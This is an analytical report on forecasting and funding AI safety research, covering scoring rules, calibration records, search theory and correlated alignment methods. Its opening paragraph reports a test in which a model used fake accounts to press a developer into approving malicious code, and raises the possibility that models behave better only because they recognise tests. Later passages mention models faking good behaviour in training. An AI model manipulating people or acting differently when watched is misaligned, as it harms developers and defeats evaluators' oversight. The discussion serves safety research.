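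A dispute about Anthropic's newer models shows how hard it can be to interpret an apparent improvement. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. The change is progress for alignment research if training explains it, but bad news if the models have merely learned to recognise tests.

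Low risk today isn't much evidence that safety research has succeeded. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could not have settled how well the alignment training worked.

Some safety research is nevertheless much more like mathematics than like a risk report. In a blinded audit, for example, the organisers know which objectives they planted, and a small panel can score each answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly describes the tasks behind its measure of AI progress as self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can apply. Since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on tasks of this kind, they may well be underestimating auditing scores too. Their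 record is much weaker evidence that they underestimate the chance of solving alignment.

### Less time to use an early result

A safety result that arrives earlier than expected may still come too late, depending on how much safety research and capabilities research each speed up. For example, if at the old pace a reliable auditing tool would take ten years and the systems that make it essential would take eight, the tool would arrive two years late.

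| Speed of research | Tool arrives after | Dangerous systems arrive after | Tool is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Both twice as fast | 5 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Capabilities twice as fast, safety 1.5 times | 6.7 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |

In the last case, an expert should expect the tool more than three years sooner but also worry more that it will be late. A survey that collected only dates would make this look like good news.

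The time available for safety research could be short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. She doesn't present that as a firm forecast, and bottlenecks could slow progress, although METR found no obvious ones for the coming year.

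Faster progress also makes the example question harder, because its 18-month rule requires the test to use recent models. If capabilities advance twice as fast, the models in a 2028 test will be further ahead of the models researchers use to develop their tools today.

### The few scored forecasts of safety progress

Scored forecasts of safety research could settle much of this argument, but hardly any exist. Stephen Casper's ten predictions about one interpretability paper are one exception. The Manifold question about OpenAI's Superalignment team resolved because the company dissolved the team, which is little evidence of how hard the research is. The 38 scored questions in the 2022 tournament ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture and AI benchmarks, and the categories Prieto analysed were benchmarks, computing power, papers and economic indicators. None of these measures whether a safety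 method works.

LEAP's questions about risk have concentrated on harm. Its ninth survey covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government limits on releasing models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The organisers have also planned a survey on AI safety and alignment. If they ask for full probability distributions on checkable results, the survey could become the first substantial record of this kind, though many of the answers would take years to score.

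Trusting the best capability forecasters' views on safety would not fill the gap. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) credits some AI forecasters with anticipating misalignment as well as capabilities. That informal record counts slightly against optimism, because these forecasters correctly predicted problems and nobody has a comparable record of predicting solutions.

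For the example question, the capability record justifies a modest increase in Expert L's 9% estimate that auditors will pass if someone runs the test. A funder might think there is a 30% chance that auditing scores will behave like other AI benchmarks, and that auditors would then have a 25% chance of passing. If L's 9% is right otherwise, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 9%, or about 14%. The 30% is a guess, and the funder should lower it if new models turn out to be better at hiding their objectives than the tools are at finding them.

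The same reasoning should not raise her 60% estimate that someone runs the test, because that depends more on organisations than on technology. Nardo finds that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts for 2026 were mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, was roughly on track technically but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. With her 60% unchanged, the chance of a "yes" rises from about 5% to 8%.

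## Testing tail forecasts before and after they come due

The example question will resolve only once, at the end of 2028, and that result will be weak evidence about whether the funder's 8% was a good forecast. To learn more, an organiser has to collect many forecasts, score them all the same way, and run whatever checks are possible before the results arrive.

### How many forecasts it takes

An expert who correctly gives a 5% chance to each of 20 independent results will see no successes 36% of the time. If the true chance of each was 10%, she was too pessimistic, but she would still see no successes 12% of the time. A record with no successes is therefore only about three times as likely if her forecasts were correct as if the true chances were double what she said.

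Suppose an expert gives each of a set of events a 5% chance, but such events really happen 10% of the time. An organiser who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a calibrated expert needs about 150 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. If the events really happen 20% of the time, about 25 questions are enough.

Correlated questions carry less information. If the 150 questions come in batches of ten, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the organiser needs 2.8 times as many (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 420. Questions about interpretability could easily be this correlated, since one new method or one developer's refusal to share its models could affect a whole batch. Adding experts who all answer the same questions doesn't help, because ten experts forecasting the same 20 results still produce only 20 outcomes. The experts could divide 150 different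 questions between them, but that would test the panel as a group and show little about any one member.

If AI safety produced ten checkable long shots a year, collecting 150 would take fifteen years, and old forecasts can't make up the shortfall. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found them very hard to learn from. Most lacked probabilities, and many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts. An organiser should therefore decide at the start who will score the forecasts, when, and against what simple baseline.

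### How scores treat small probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by reporting true beliefs. The Brier score, or squared error, is one example. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *r*, then

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, so the best report is *r* = *p*. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(*r*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, is also proper. The two scores treat small probabilities very differently.

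| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Under the Brier score, someone who said 0.1% before a breakthrough does hardly any worse than someone who said 1%. Saying 1% when the true chance is 5% also adds the same penalty, on average, as saying 46% when it is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first of these errors adds about 13 times as much penalty as the second. A funder would probably also consider the first error worse, since it could mean rejecting a project that deserved money.

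The choice of scoring rule can determine which expert scores better. Suppose 20 independent results each have a 10% chance of success, and one expert correctly says 10% every time while another says 1%. The second expert gets the better Brier score if there is at most one success, which happens 39% of the time. She gets the better logarithmic score only if there are no successes, which happens 12% of the time.

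The logarithmic score has its own drawback, which is that anyone who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and even 0.01% can ruin a long record. Forecasters protect themselves by refusing to go below some minimum. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a survey of forecasting bots in autumn 2025, capping extreme predictions was the practice most strongly linked to success among the winners (a correlation of 0.48). A cap is sensible in a contest, but a funder can't learn from a bot that never goes below 1% whether a breakthrough has a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance.

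### Scoring a whole distribution

If an expert gives a full distribution for the share of planted objectives that auditors will find, an organiser can use the continuous ranked probability score. It works by applying the Brier score at every possible threshold and adding up the results:

score = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the expert's probability that the result will be *z* or lower, *y* is the actual result, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the result was *z* or lower and 0 otherwise. A tail-weighted version gives each threshold a weight, for example 1 for thresholds of 90% and above and 0 for the rest.

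Expert Q, from the earlier pooling example, expects auditors to find 20–60% of objectives, and Expert R expects 70–100%. Each treats all values in their range as equally likely. The scores below are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Auditors find | Ordinary score, Q | Ordinary score, R | Tail-weighted score, Q | Tail-weighted score, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 46.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
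| 50% | 5.8 | 30.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If auditors find 50%, Q gets a perfect tail-weighted score for having ruled out success. Anyone else who gives rare successes no chance would also score perfectly until one occurs. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found this problem in simulations with 100 observations. They compared two forecasts of data in which extreme results were more common than a bell curve implies. As they moved the weight further into the tail, the score increasingly favoured the forecast that gave extreme results too little probability.

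Lerch and colleagues generally found little benefit from tail weighting, even in a simulation they had designed to favour it. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, implies that the ordinary logarithmic score is close to the best way to tell which one. An organiser interested in breakthroughs should therefore use ordinary scores on all the forecasts and report tail-weighted scores as extra detail.

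### Scoring only the successes

After a breakthrough, people look for whoever predicted it, which rewards bad forecasting. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a forecaster who made perfect use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 standard deviations to each of those forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of results alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

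The same reversal appeared in real forecasts of US growth and inflation. The statistical model that did best over the whole period from 1985 to 2011 mostly did worse than a simpler one when the researchers counted only quarters with very low growth or high inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models even seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

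Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an event if they expect their forecasts to be checked only when the event happens. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how they gain great credit if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. For example, a researcher who announces every year that interpretability is about to succeed will look like a visionary if it eventually does.

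Giving successes extra weight creates a milder version of the same problem. If an organiser multiplies the score by ten whenever a success happens, an expert who believes the chance is 10% gets her best expected score by reporting

(10 × 0.1) ÷ (10 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

An organiser can safely group forecasts by the probability the expert gave, for example by taking every result that experts put at around 10% and counting how many happened. It is a mistake to review only the results that happened to see who had given them high probabilities.

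### What no score can show about a tail

Even unlimited data would leave some beliefs untestable. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by the most extreme features of their tails, such as the highest value a forecaster considers possible.

Suppose one expert is certain that auditors will never find more than 80% of objectives. A second expert agrees but allows a one-in-a-million chance that auditors find all of them. The highest results they consider possible are 20 percentage points apart, but their expected continuous ranked probability scores differ by only about 0.00000000002 percentage points, whichever expert is right. The proof extends this idea to every proper score. Mixing a tiny amount of a more extreme distribution into a forecast can completely change the forecast's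 most extreme features while changing its expected score by as little as the forecaster likes.

This matters less for funding decisions than it might seem. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, and proper scores can test that. Proper scores can also test a forecast probability of passing a fixed mark. But an organiser should not expect to score an answer to "What is the best that could possibly happen?" *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning about tails and adds that testing forecasts of rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

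A suitable score for an expert's 10% date gives a penalty of 0.1 points for each year that success comes after the date and 0.9 points for each year that it comes before. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting the date by which she thinks success has a 10% chance. The organiser can treat any problem still unsolved in 2040 as if it were solved that year, so that problems that are never solved can be scored too. This doesn't change the best answer for an expert whose 10% date is before 2040.

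### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper published his ten predictions in May 2024, shortly before Anthropic released its paper on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can tell what each one represents. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists the predictions, which ranged from routine demonstrations to results that would have been major advances.

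| The paper would include | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Edits to a few hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the tool's training data | 25% | No |
| Further training through the features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
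| Using the tool to remove abilities that were not in its training data | 20% | No |
| Detecting anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand attacks on its features | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new bug that was not in the tool's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each prediction that came true and −*p* for each that didn't. The total, −0.74, is the number of predictions that came true (3) minus the sum of his probabilities (3.74). He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations and began to worry that its main purpose was to make Anthropic look safe.

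His own probabilities give less reason for disappointment. If the results were independent, there was a 33% chance that none of the seven harder ones would happen. The standard deviation of the total was about 1.0, so a score of −0.74 is well within the range expected from chance. His complaint that Anthropic had not compared its tool with simpler methods may be right, but it doesn't depend on the score.

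The total also doesn't measure how accurate Casper's forecasts were. He could have made it positive by giving every prediction 0%, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. His average Brier score, which does measure accuracy, was an excellent 0.022. But he had pointed out beforehand that earlier research already contained examples of the first three results. Someone who gave 100% to everything researchers had done before and 0% to everything else would have scored a perfect zero. That rule would beat almost any forecaster until the first breakthrough, which it would have given a 0% chance.

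The follow-up Manifold market was on whether researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It stood at 16% when 15 people had traded, and later resolved "no". A 16% forecast should be followed by a "no" most of the time, so this result is only weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. The all-or-nothing threshold also discarded most of the information, because the market would have resolved the same way whether researchers had achieved three of the results or seven. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is more informative about what happened. Their team at Google DeepMind got poor results using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks and made the method a lower priority.

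Casper's list showed that he could tell likely results from unlikely ones. It couldn't show whether his 5% should have been 1% or 15%, because he gave only two predictions that probability and both concerned the same paper. He was also the only judge of the results, and decided, for example, that the paper's search for safety-relevant features counted as a useful type of task but not as fixing a harmful behaviour.

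He later published eight more predictions, with probabilities adding up to 1.65, about the next such paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that if the team achieved any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result alone. The score would then depend on how researchers divide their work into papers. The DeepMind researcher recommended giving the predictions deadlines instead, which the milestone ladder for the example question already has.

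### A funder's 743 forecasts

Grant-makers have a much longer record. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to attach probabilities to what each grant will achieve. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all their fields and had scored 743 as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found the forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall, but less so at the extremes. The counts below come from Open Philanthropy's notes to that review.

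| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Staff gave the events in the lowest group an average probability of 6%. Prieto reports that 12% of them happened, slightly more than the counts imply. That is about twice as often as expected, but if each event had a 6% chance, five or more would happen about 12% of the time. The result for forecasts above 90% is harder to explain by chance, even with only eight cases. If each had a 95% chance, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time.

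Only about 2% of the forecasts were about something going wrong, so the lowest-probability groups mostly contain good outcomes that staff considered unlikely. These happened more often than staff expected. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) shows the same pattern at another funder. Of its 198 resolved forecasts, those between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of them came true. Both funders were also too confident about likely events, so their staff seem to have chosen probabilities that were too extreme in both directions. This supports slightly raising a funder's own low probabilities. It is weak evidence about breakthroughs, because typical forecasts were about hiring staff, starting trials or renewing a grant.

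The most serious weakness of Prieto's data is that the people who made the forecasts usually scored them too. They might have chosen easy events to forecast or unintentionally resolved doubtful cases in their own favour. The 743 forecasts are also only 55% of the 1,345 that had come due. Staff had marked another 115 as "not assessed", sometimes because the wording was too vague, and 487 were overdue, mainly because the funder waits until it considers renewing a grant. If it is more likely to renew successful grants, the missing forecasts could include a higher proportion of surprising successes than the 743.

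The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. An organiser can split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't. Open Philanthropy reports a resolution of 0.037, and its base-rate uncertainty was 0.25 because about half of the events happened. Miscalibration was only about 0.004, equivalent to a typical gap of six percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Staff were well calibrated but could not tell successes from failures very well, probably in part because they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

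Long-range forecasts were no less accurate than short-range ones. Prieto suspects staff attempted long-range forecasts only when the question seemed manageable, so this result is no reason to trust distant forecasts of breakthroughs. Thousands more of Open Philanthropy's forecasts should have come due since 2022, but its *Internal Forecasts* lists no later review. GiveWell had concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, and it planned to repeat its own analysis every year.

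### Checks before the answer is known

A funder who has to decide this year can't wait for 150 results. The quickest substitute is a set of seed questions. Cooke's method uses these to weight experts, but they can also test a panel's small probabilities if the organiser chooses them for that purpose. For example, developers and academic groups could withhold the results of 150 audits and interpretability experiments while panellists estimate the chance that each result passed a high threshold. At a minute each, the estimates would take two and a half hours.

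The organiser has to draw the experiments at random. A set chosen for its surprising results would make cautious experts look too pessimistic, which repeats the mistake of scoring only the successes. The results must also be unpublished, or the test will measure memory. Even a good set consists mostly of ordinary experiments, so an expert who is calibrated on them could still misjudge a result that depends on a new idea.

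Another approach is to test the forecasters rather than their forecasts. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), 1,194 people took cognitive tests and forecast 36 time series. The paper describes a way to score the cognitive tests as people finish them, so an organiser could screen a panel on the day it meets. But a good general forecaster may still be poor at judging 5% chances, and 36 questions are too few to test that skill.

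Coherence checks take almost no effort. An organiser can ask for the chance of success by the end of 2028 and, a week later, for the date with a 10% chance of success. An expert who answers 20% and then 2032 has contradicted herself. A good forecaster should pass such checks, but passing is little evidence of accuracy, since someone who gives every breakthrough a 0% chance is also coherent.

Repeat interviews can expose two further problems. If an expert says 9% in March and 4% in April, and can't name any new evidence, the difference is mostly noise, and the average of the two is probably better than either. Over a longer period, an organiser can check whether she changes her mind too much. If her beliefs are coherent, then from her first forecast to the final result,

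expected sum of squared changes = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the first forecast. For an expert who starts at 10%, the sum should average 0.09. If she goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and up to 40% again, she has already reached 0.27. One question can exceed the average by chance. A sudden jump from 10% to success, for example, adds 0.81. If most of her questions exceed it, she is overreacting to news.

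An expert can also revise her forecast too little. If the 8% chance of a "yes" by the end of 2028 is spread evenly over two years, it should fall to about 4% after a year with no progress. If she still says 8%, she is in effect treating the deadline as if it were still two years away.

Early milestones provide real outcomes to test forecasts against, and moderately likely ones are more informative than unlikely ones. Suppose an expert's odds are always half what they should be. Detecting this takes about 180 independent questions if she says 5% each time, but only about 55 if she says 50%. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that she makes the same error at both levels, and someone who is good at forecasting the next benchmark score can still be very bad at forecasting a breakthrough.

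Finally, organisers can score forecasters against one another. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, members of one group earn more the closer they come to the forecast of another group working on the same question. If both groups are careful and have the same evidence, each person's best guess at the other group's answer should be close to the truth. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes and found that reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no incentive. The forecasts were slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under ordinary proper scoring, and people spent as much time and consulted as many sources under both. It is unclear whether these results would hold in other settings.

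The usual objection to the method is that it rewards conformity, which is especially serious for optimistic tails. Suppose expert P puts the chance that auditors will pass at 40% because of a result nobody else has seen. If she expects the other group to say 5%, she gets the best score by also saying 5%, and the organiser never learns about her evidence. The method therefore suits questions on which everyone can see the same evidence. For other questions, an organiser can ask P for both her prediction of the other group's answer and her own estimate, and score the second only when the question resolves. If the two differed by 35 percentage points, the organiser would have good reason to ask what she has seen.

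## Calculating how much to stake on an unlikely success

A funder who trusts an estimate still has to decide how much to spend. The same 10% chance of success can justify funding a project before all others or not funding it at all, depending on the value of success, the cost, the time left and the alternatives.

### Trying the long shot first

Suppose a funder can support two research projects and would use only the better result. Project A has a 50% chance of producing something worth $50 million, and Project B has a 10% chance of producing something worth $200 million. Each costs $5 million, and a failure is worth nothing. A has the higher expected net gain, at $20 million (0.5 × 50 − 5) compared with $15 million for B (0.1 × 200 − 5).

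The funder should nevertheless start with B, according to a rule that Weitzman (1979) proved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. The rule gives each project a reservation value, *z*. If the funder already has a result worth *z*, a project that produces *X* helps only when *X* is higher, and then only by the difference. The reservation value is the point at which this expected improvement just covers the cost:

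E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)] = cost.

For a project that costs *c* and pays *R* with probability *p*, or otherwise nothing, this becomes *p*(*R* − *z*) = *c*, so

*z* = *R* − *c* ÷ *p*.

That gives 40 for A (50 − 5 ÷ 0.5) and 150 for B (200 − 5 ÷ 0.1). The funder tries the project with the highest *z* first and stops once the best result so far is worth more than the *z* of every project left.

The funder tries B first because a success with B would make A unnecessary. After a success with A, worth $50 million, the funder would still pay to try B. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example the same way.

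If B's true chance of success is only 3%, its *z* falls to about 33 and A should go first. The order switches at about 3.1%. The table gives the expected net gain, in millions of dollars, from each way of proceeding.

| What the funder does | B has a 10% chance | B has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tries only A | 20 | 20 |
| Tries only B | 15 | 1 |
| Tries A first, then B if still worthwhile | 32.5 | 20.5 |
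| Tries B first, then A if still worthwhile | 33 | 20.4 |
| Tries both at once | 32.5 | 20.25 |

If B has a 10% chance of success, the right order gains only half a million dollars, because it saves the cost of A one time in ten. In Weitzman's own example, a research department chooses between two production processes, and starting with the long shot raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3.

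Errors about B's chance can cost much more. A funder who thinks B has a 10% chance of success when it has 3% wrongly starts with B and loses about $0.1 million on average. A funder who thinks the chance is 3% when it is 10% starts with A and stops if A succeeds, which loses $5.5 million. Underestimating B's chance is the worse mistake here because B costs little compared with its prize.

Only results above *z* affect a project's place in the order. If B's failures were worth $20 million instead of nothing, its average would rise by $18 million, but its *z* would still be 150. An expert could therefore badly misjudge B's median without changing the order, but misjudging the chance of a $200 million result could reverse it.

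However, a project shouldn't get priority just because it is unlikely to succeed. If two methods would produce the same auditing tool, the funder should start with the one that offers the higher chance of success per dollar.

### What a deadline changes

Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic and offered the rule as "a rough planning guide of sorts". Several of those assumptions fit safety research badly.

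| Assumption | Problem in safety research | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to try the projects one after another | Dangerous systems may arrive first | The funder may have to choose one project, or run several at once |
| Projects succeed or fail independently | They may share an obstacle, such as access to frontier models | One failure should lower the estimates for the others |
| Only the best result has any value | Developers combine several safety methods | A second, smaller success is still worth having |
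| A finished project reveals its value | A model may merely have learned to recognise the test | The funder may stop too soon |
| The funder pays the full cost before learning anything | Early experiments are often informative | A small pilot may come first |

The time limit matters most. If there is time for only one project, the funder should compare averages, and B needs a 12.5% chance of success to beat A. If there is time to try both in turn, a 3.1% chance is enough to put B first. An expert estimate of 10% for B therefore favors A if the funder expects dangerous systems to arrive before a second project could be tried, and favors starting with B if not.

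A funder with enough money for both A and B can avoid this choice by running them together. That costs, on average, only half a million dollars more than starting with B and waiting. Waiting isn't worth the saving if it would cut the value of A's result by more than about 2%.

False successes also weaken the case for stopping. If one in ten of B's failures looks like a success, an apparent success is real only 53% of the time. The funder should then pay for A as well, provided it would discover a false success in time to use A's result.

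Developers might also use a method that nobody has properly tested. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that allowing this in a search can change both the best order in which to test the options and the best time to stop. Skipping the test saves resources, but the method may turn out to be worse than expected. For a safety method, that could mean a catastrophe, and Weitzman's rule doesn't account for aversion to that kind of risk because it maximises the average result.

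### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The calculation for Projects A and B starts from a known chance of success, but for some problems nobody can say whether the solution needs a thousand researcher-years or a hundred thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple starting point for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that a problem is solved once it has received a fixed but unknown amount of effort, and that this amount is log-uniform over a plausible range, so each doubling of total effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it.

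If *n* researcher-years have already failed and the most the problem could need is *y*, then

P(the next *m* years succeed) = ln((*n* + *m*) ÷ *n*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *n*).

If 1,000 researcher-years have been spent without success and the upper limit is 100,000, the chance of success in the next 1,000 is ln 2 ÷ ln 100, or about 15%. If those fail too, the chance in the following 1,000 is about 10%. The lower end of the original range doesn't affect these chances, because the failures so far have already ruled it out.

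The 15% depends on several guesses.

| Assumption changed | Chance that the next 1,000 years succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The upper limit is 1,000,000 years | 10% |
| The upper limit is 10,000 years | 30% |
| Only 300 of the past 1,000 years were relevant to the problem | 25% |
| There is a 40% chance that the problem has no solution | 9% |
| The solution needs at least 3,000 years in total | 0% |

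Because of the logarithm, raising the upper limit tenfold lowers the answer by only a third. Cotton-Barratt considers this an advantage, since the limit is the hardest part to guess. The last row of the table is a more serious problem. He accepts that the model fails when people can see that success is not close, or when they know that some long, routine task has to come first. The LessWrong author who guessed that alignment has had 10,000 person-years of work and is 10–20% done holds a view of this kind. That guess implies that at least 40,000 more person-years are needed, so the next 1,000 have no chance of success. The log-uniform model, with the same 10,000 person-years and a limit of 100,000, gives them about a 4% chance.

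Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. One parameter controls how quickly the chance of success falls as effort grows, and he sees no obvious way to choose its value in advance. A value of 0.2 gives a 13% chance of success from the next doubling of effort, and a value of 0.5 gives 29%.

Researchers could test the log-uniform assumption by collecting, say, 100 historical problems that had each absorbed 1,000 researcher-years without success and that looked as open-ended as alignment does, then counting how many were solved in the next 1,000 researcher-years. If the model and the limit of 100,000 researcher-years are about right, the count should usually be between 8 and 22. The list would have to include problems that people abandoned. Researchers would probably disagree most about which past effort to count as relevant.

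Even a good estimate of the field's chance is not the value of one funder's contribution. In a second post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that extra research mostly brings a solution forward instead of creating one that would never have existed. His simplest formula is

benefit per dollar = *p* × *B* ÷ (*S* × ln(*y* ÷ *n*)),

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *S* is the current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success before effort reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion he guesses at a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold. That makes each extra dollar worth about $22.

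The formula suits a technology that is useful every year once it exists. Getting a safety method a year earlier may be worth almost nothing unless the method then arrives just before dangerous systems instead of just after. Suppose other people will put in 1,000 more researcher-years before dangerous systems arrive, and a funder can add 100. The chance of success in time rises from 15.1% to 16.1%. At $500,000 per researcher-year, the funder pays $50 million for about one percentage point, which is worthwhile if success in time is worth more than about $4.7 billion. Crediting the grant with the whole 15% would overstate its value fifteenfold.

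### Approaches that fail together

If interpretability and scalable oversight each have a 10% chance of success, and their outcomes are independent, adding the second raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 19%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%.

An interviewer can find out where an expert stands between these extremes by also asking, "If interpretability fails, how likely is scalable oversight to succeed?" If the answer is *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.10 + 0.90 × *q*. An expert who says 5% has a combined estimate of 14.5%, so the second approach adds 4.5 points. A third approach with only a 5% chance, but independent of interpretability, would add just as much to interpretability alone, so ranking approaches by their separate chances would not show how much each adds.

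*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for weaknesses shared by seven alignment techniques. It checks each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model) are all inexpensive to use today, but they share almost all their weaknesses. AI debate and representation engineering (an interpretability method that alters a model's internal representations of concepts) share only one. Both could fail if a model that behaves well in training generalises badly to new situations.

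Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. This follows from the arithmetic of correlated approaches, but they call their classification of each technique's weaknesses exploratory. Their text describes deception as a possible problem for iterated amplification, while their table marks that technique as safe from it. Counting shared weaknesses also ignores how likely each one is. If there is a 50% chance that models generalise badly enough to defeat both debate and representation engineering, there is at least a 50% chance that both fail, however few other weaknesses they share. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) warn in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that the correlation between lines of research is hard to determine, especially when they have different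 goals and methods.

Correlation does have one advantage, because each result carries information about the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a project whose result is highly correlated with the rest. If one cheap experiment could show whether models trained to hide an objective leave any readable trace, it could save the cost of several interpretability projects that depend on the answer.

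### The estimate that looks best

Funders usually compare many proposals and choose those with the highest estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if nobody is biased, the chosen projects turn out worse than estimated on average. This happens because the highest estimates are likely to be too high by chance.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three projects are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 projects, the figure is about two, as *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* notes. The problem shrinks when some projects are much better than others, but more slowly than the original paper implied. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen project's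 estimate is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22, even though the funder chooses the best project 73% of the time.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar projects. Suppose an expert gives a project a 30% chance in a field where 5% of such projects succeed. Giving the two figures equal weight in log-odds means taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√(0.429 × 0.0526) = 0.150,

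which is a probability of about 13%.

Equal weights are right only if the random error in experts' estimates is about as large as the real variation between projects. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the real differences, the expert's figure should get 80% of the weight and the answer is 22%. If it is twice as large, her figure should get 20% and the answer is 7%. If the field average is really 1%, equal weighting gives 6% instead of 13%. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and the weights from a whole set of projects at once.

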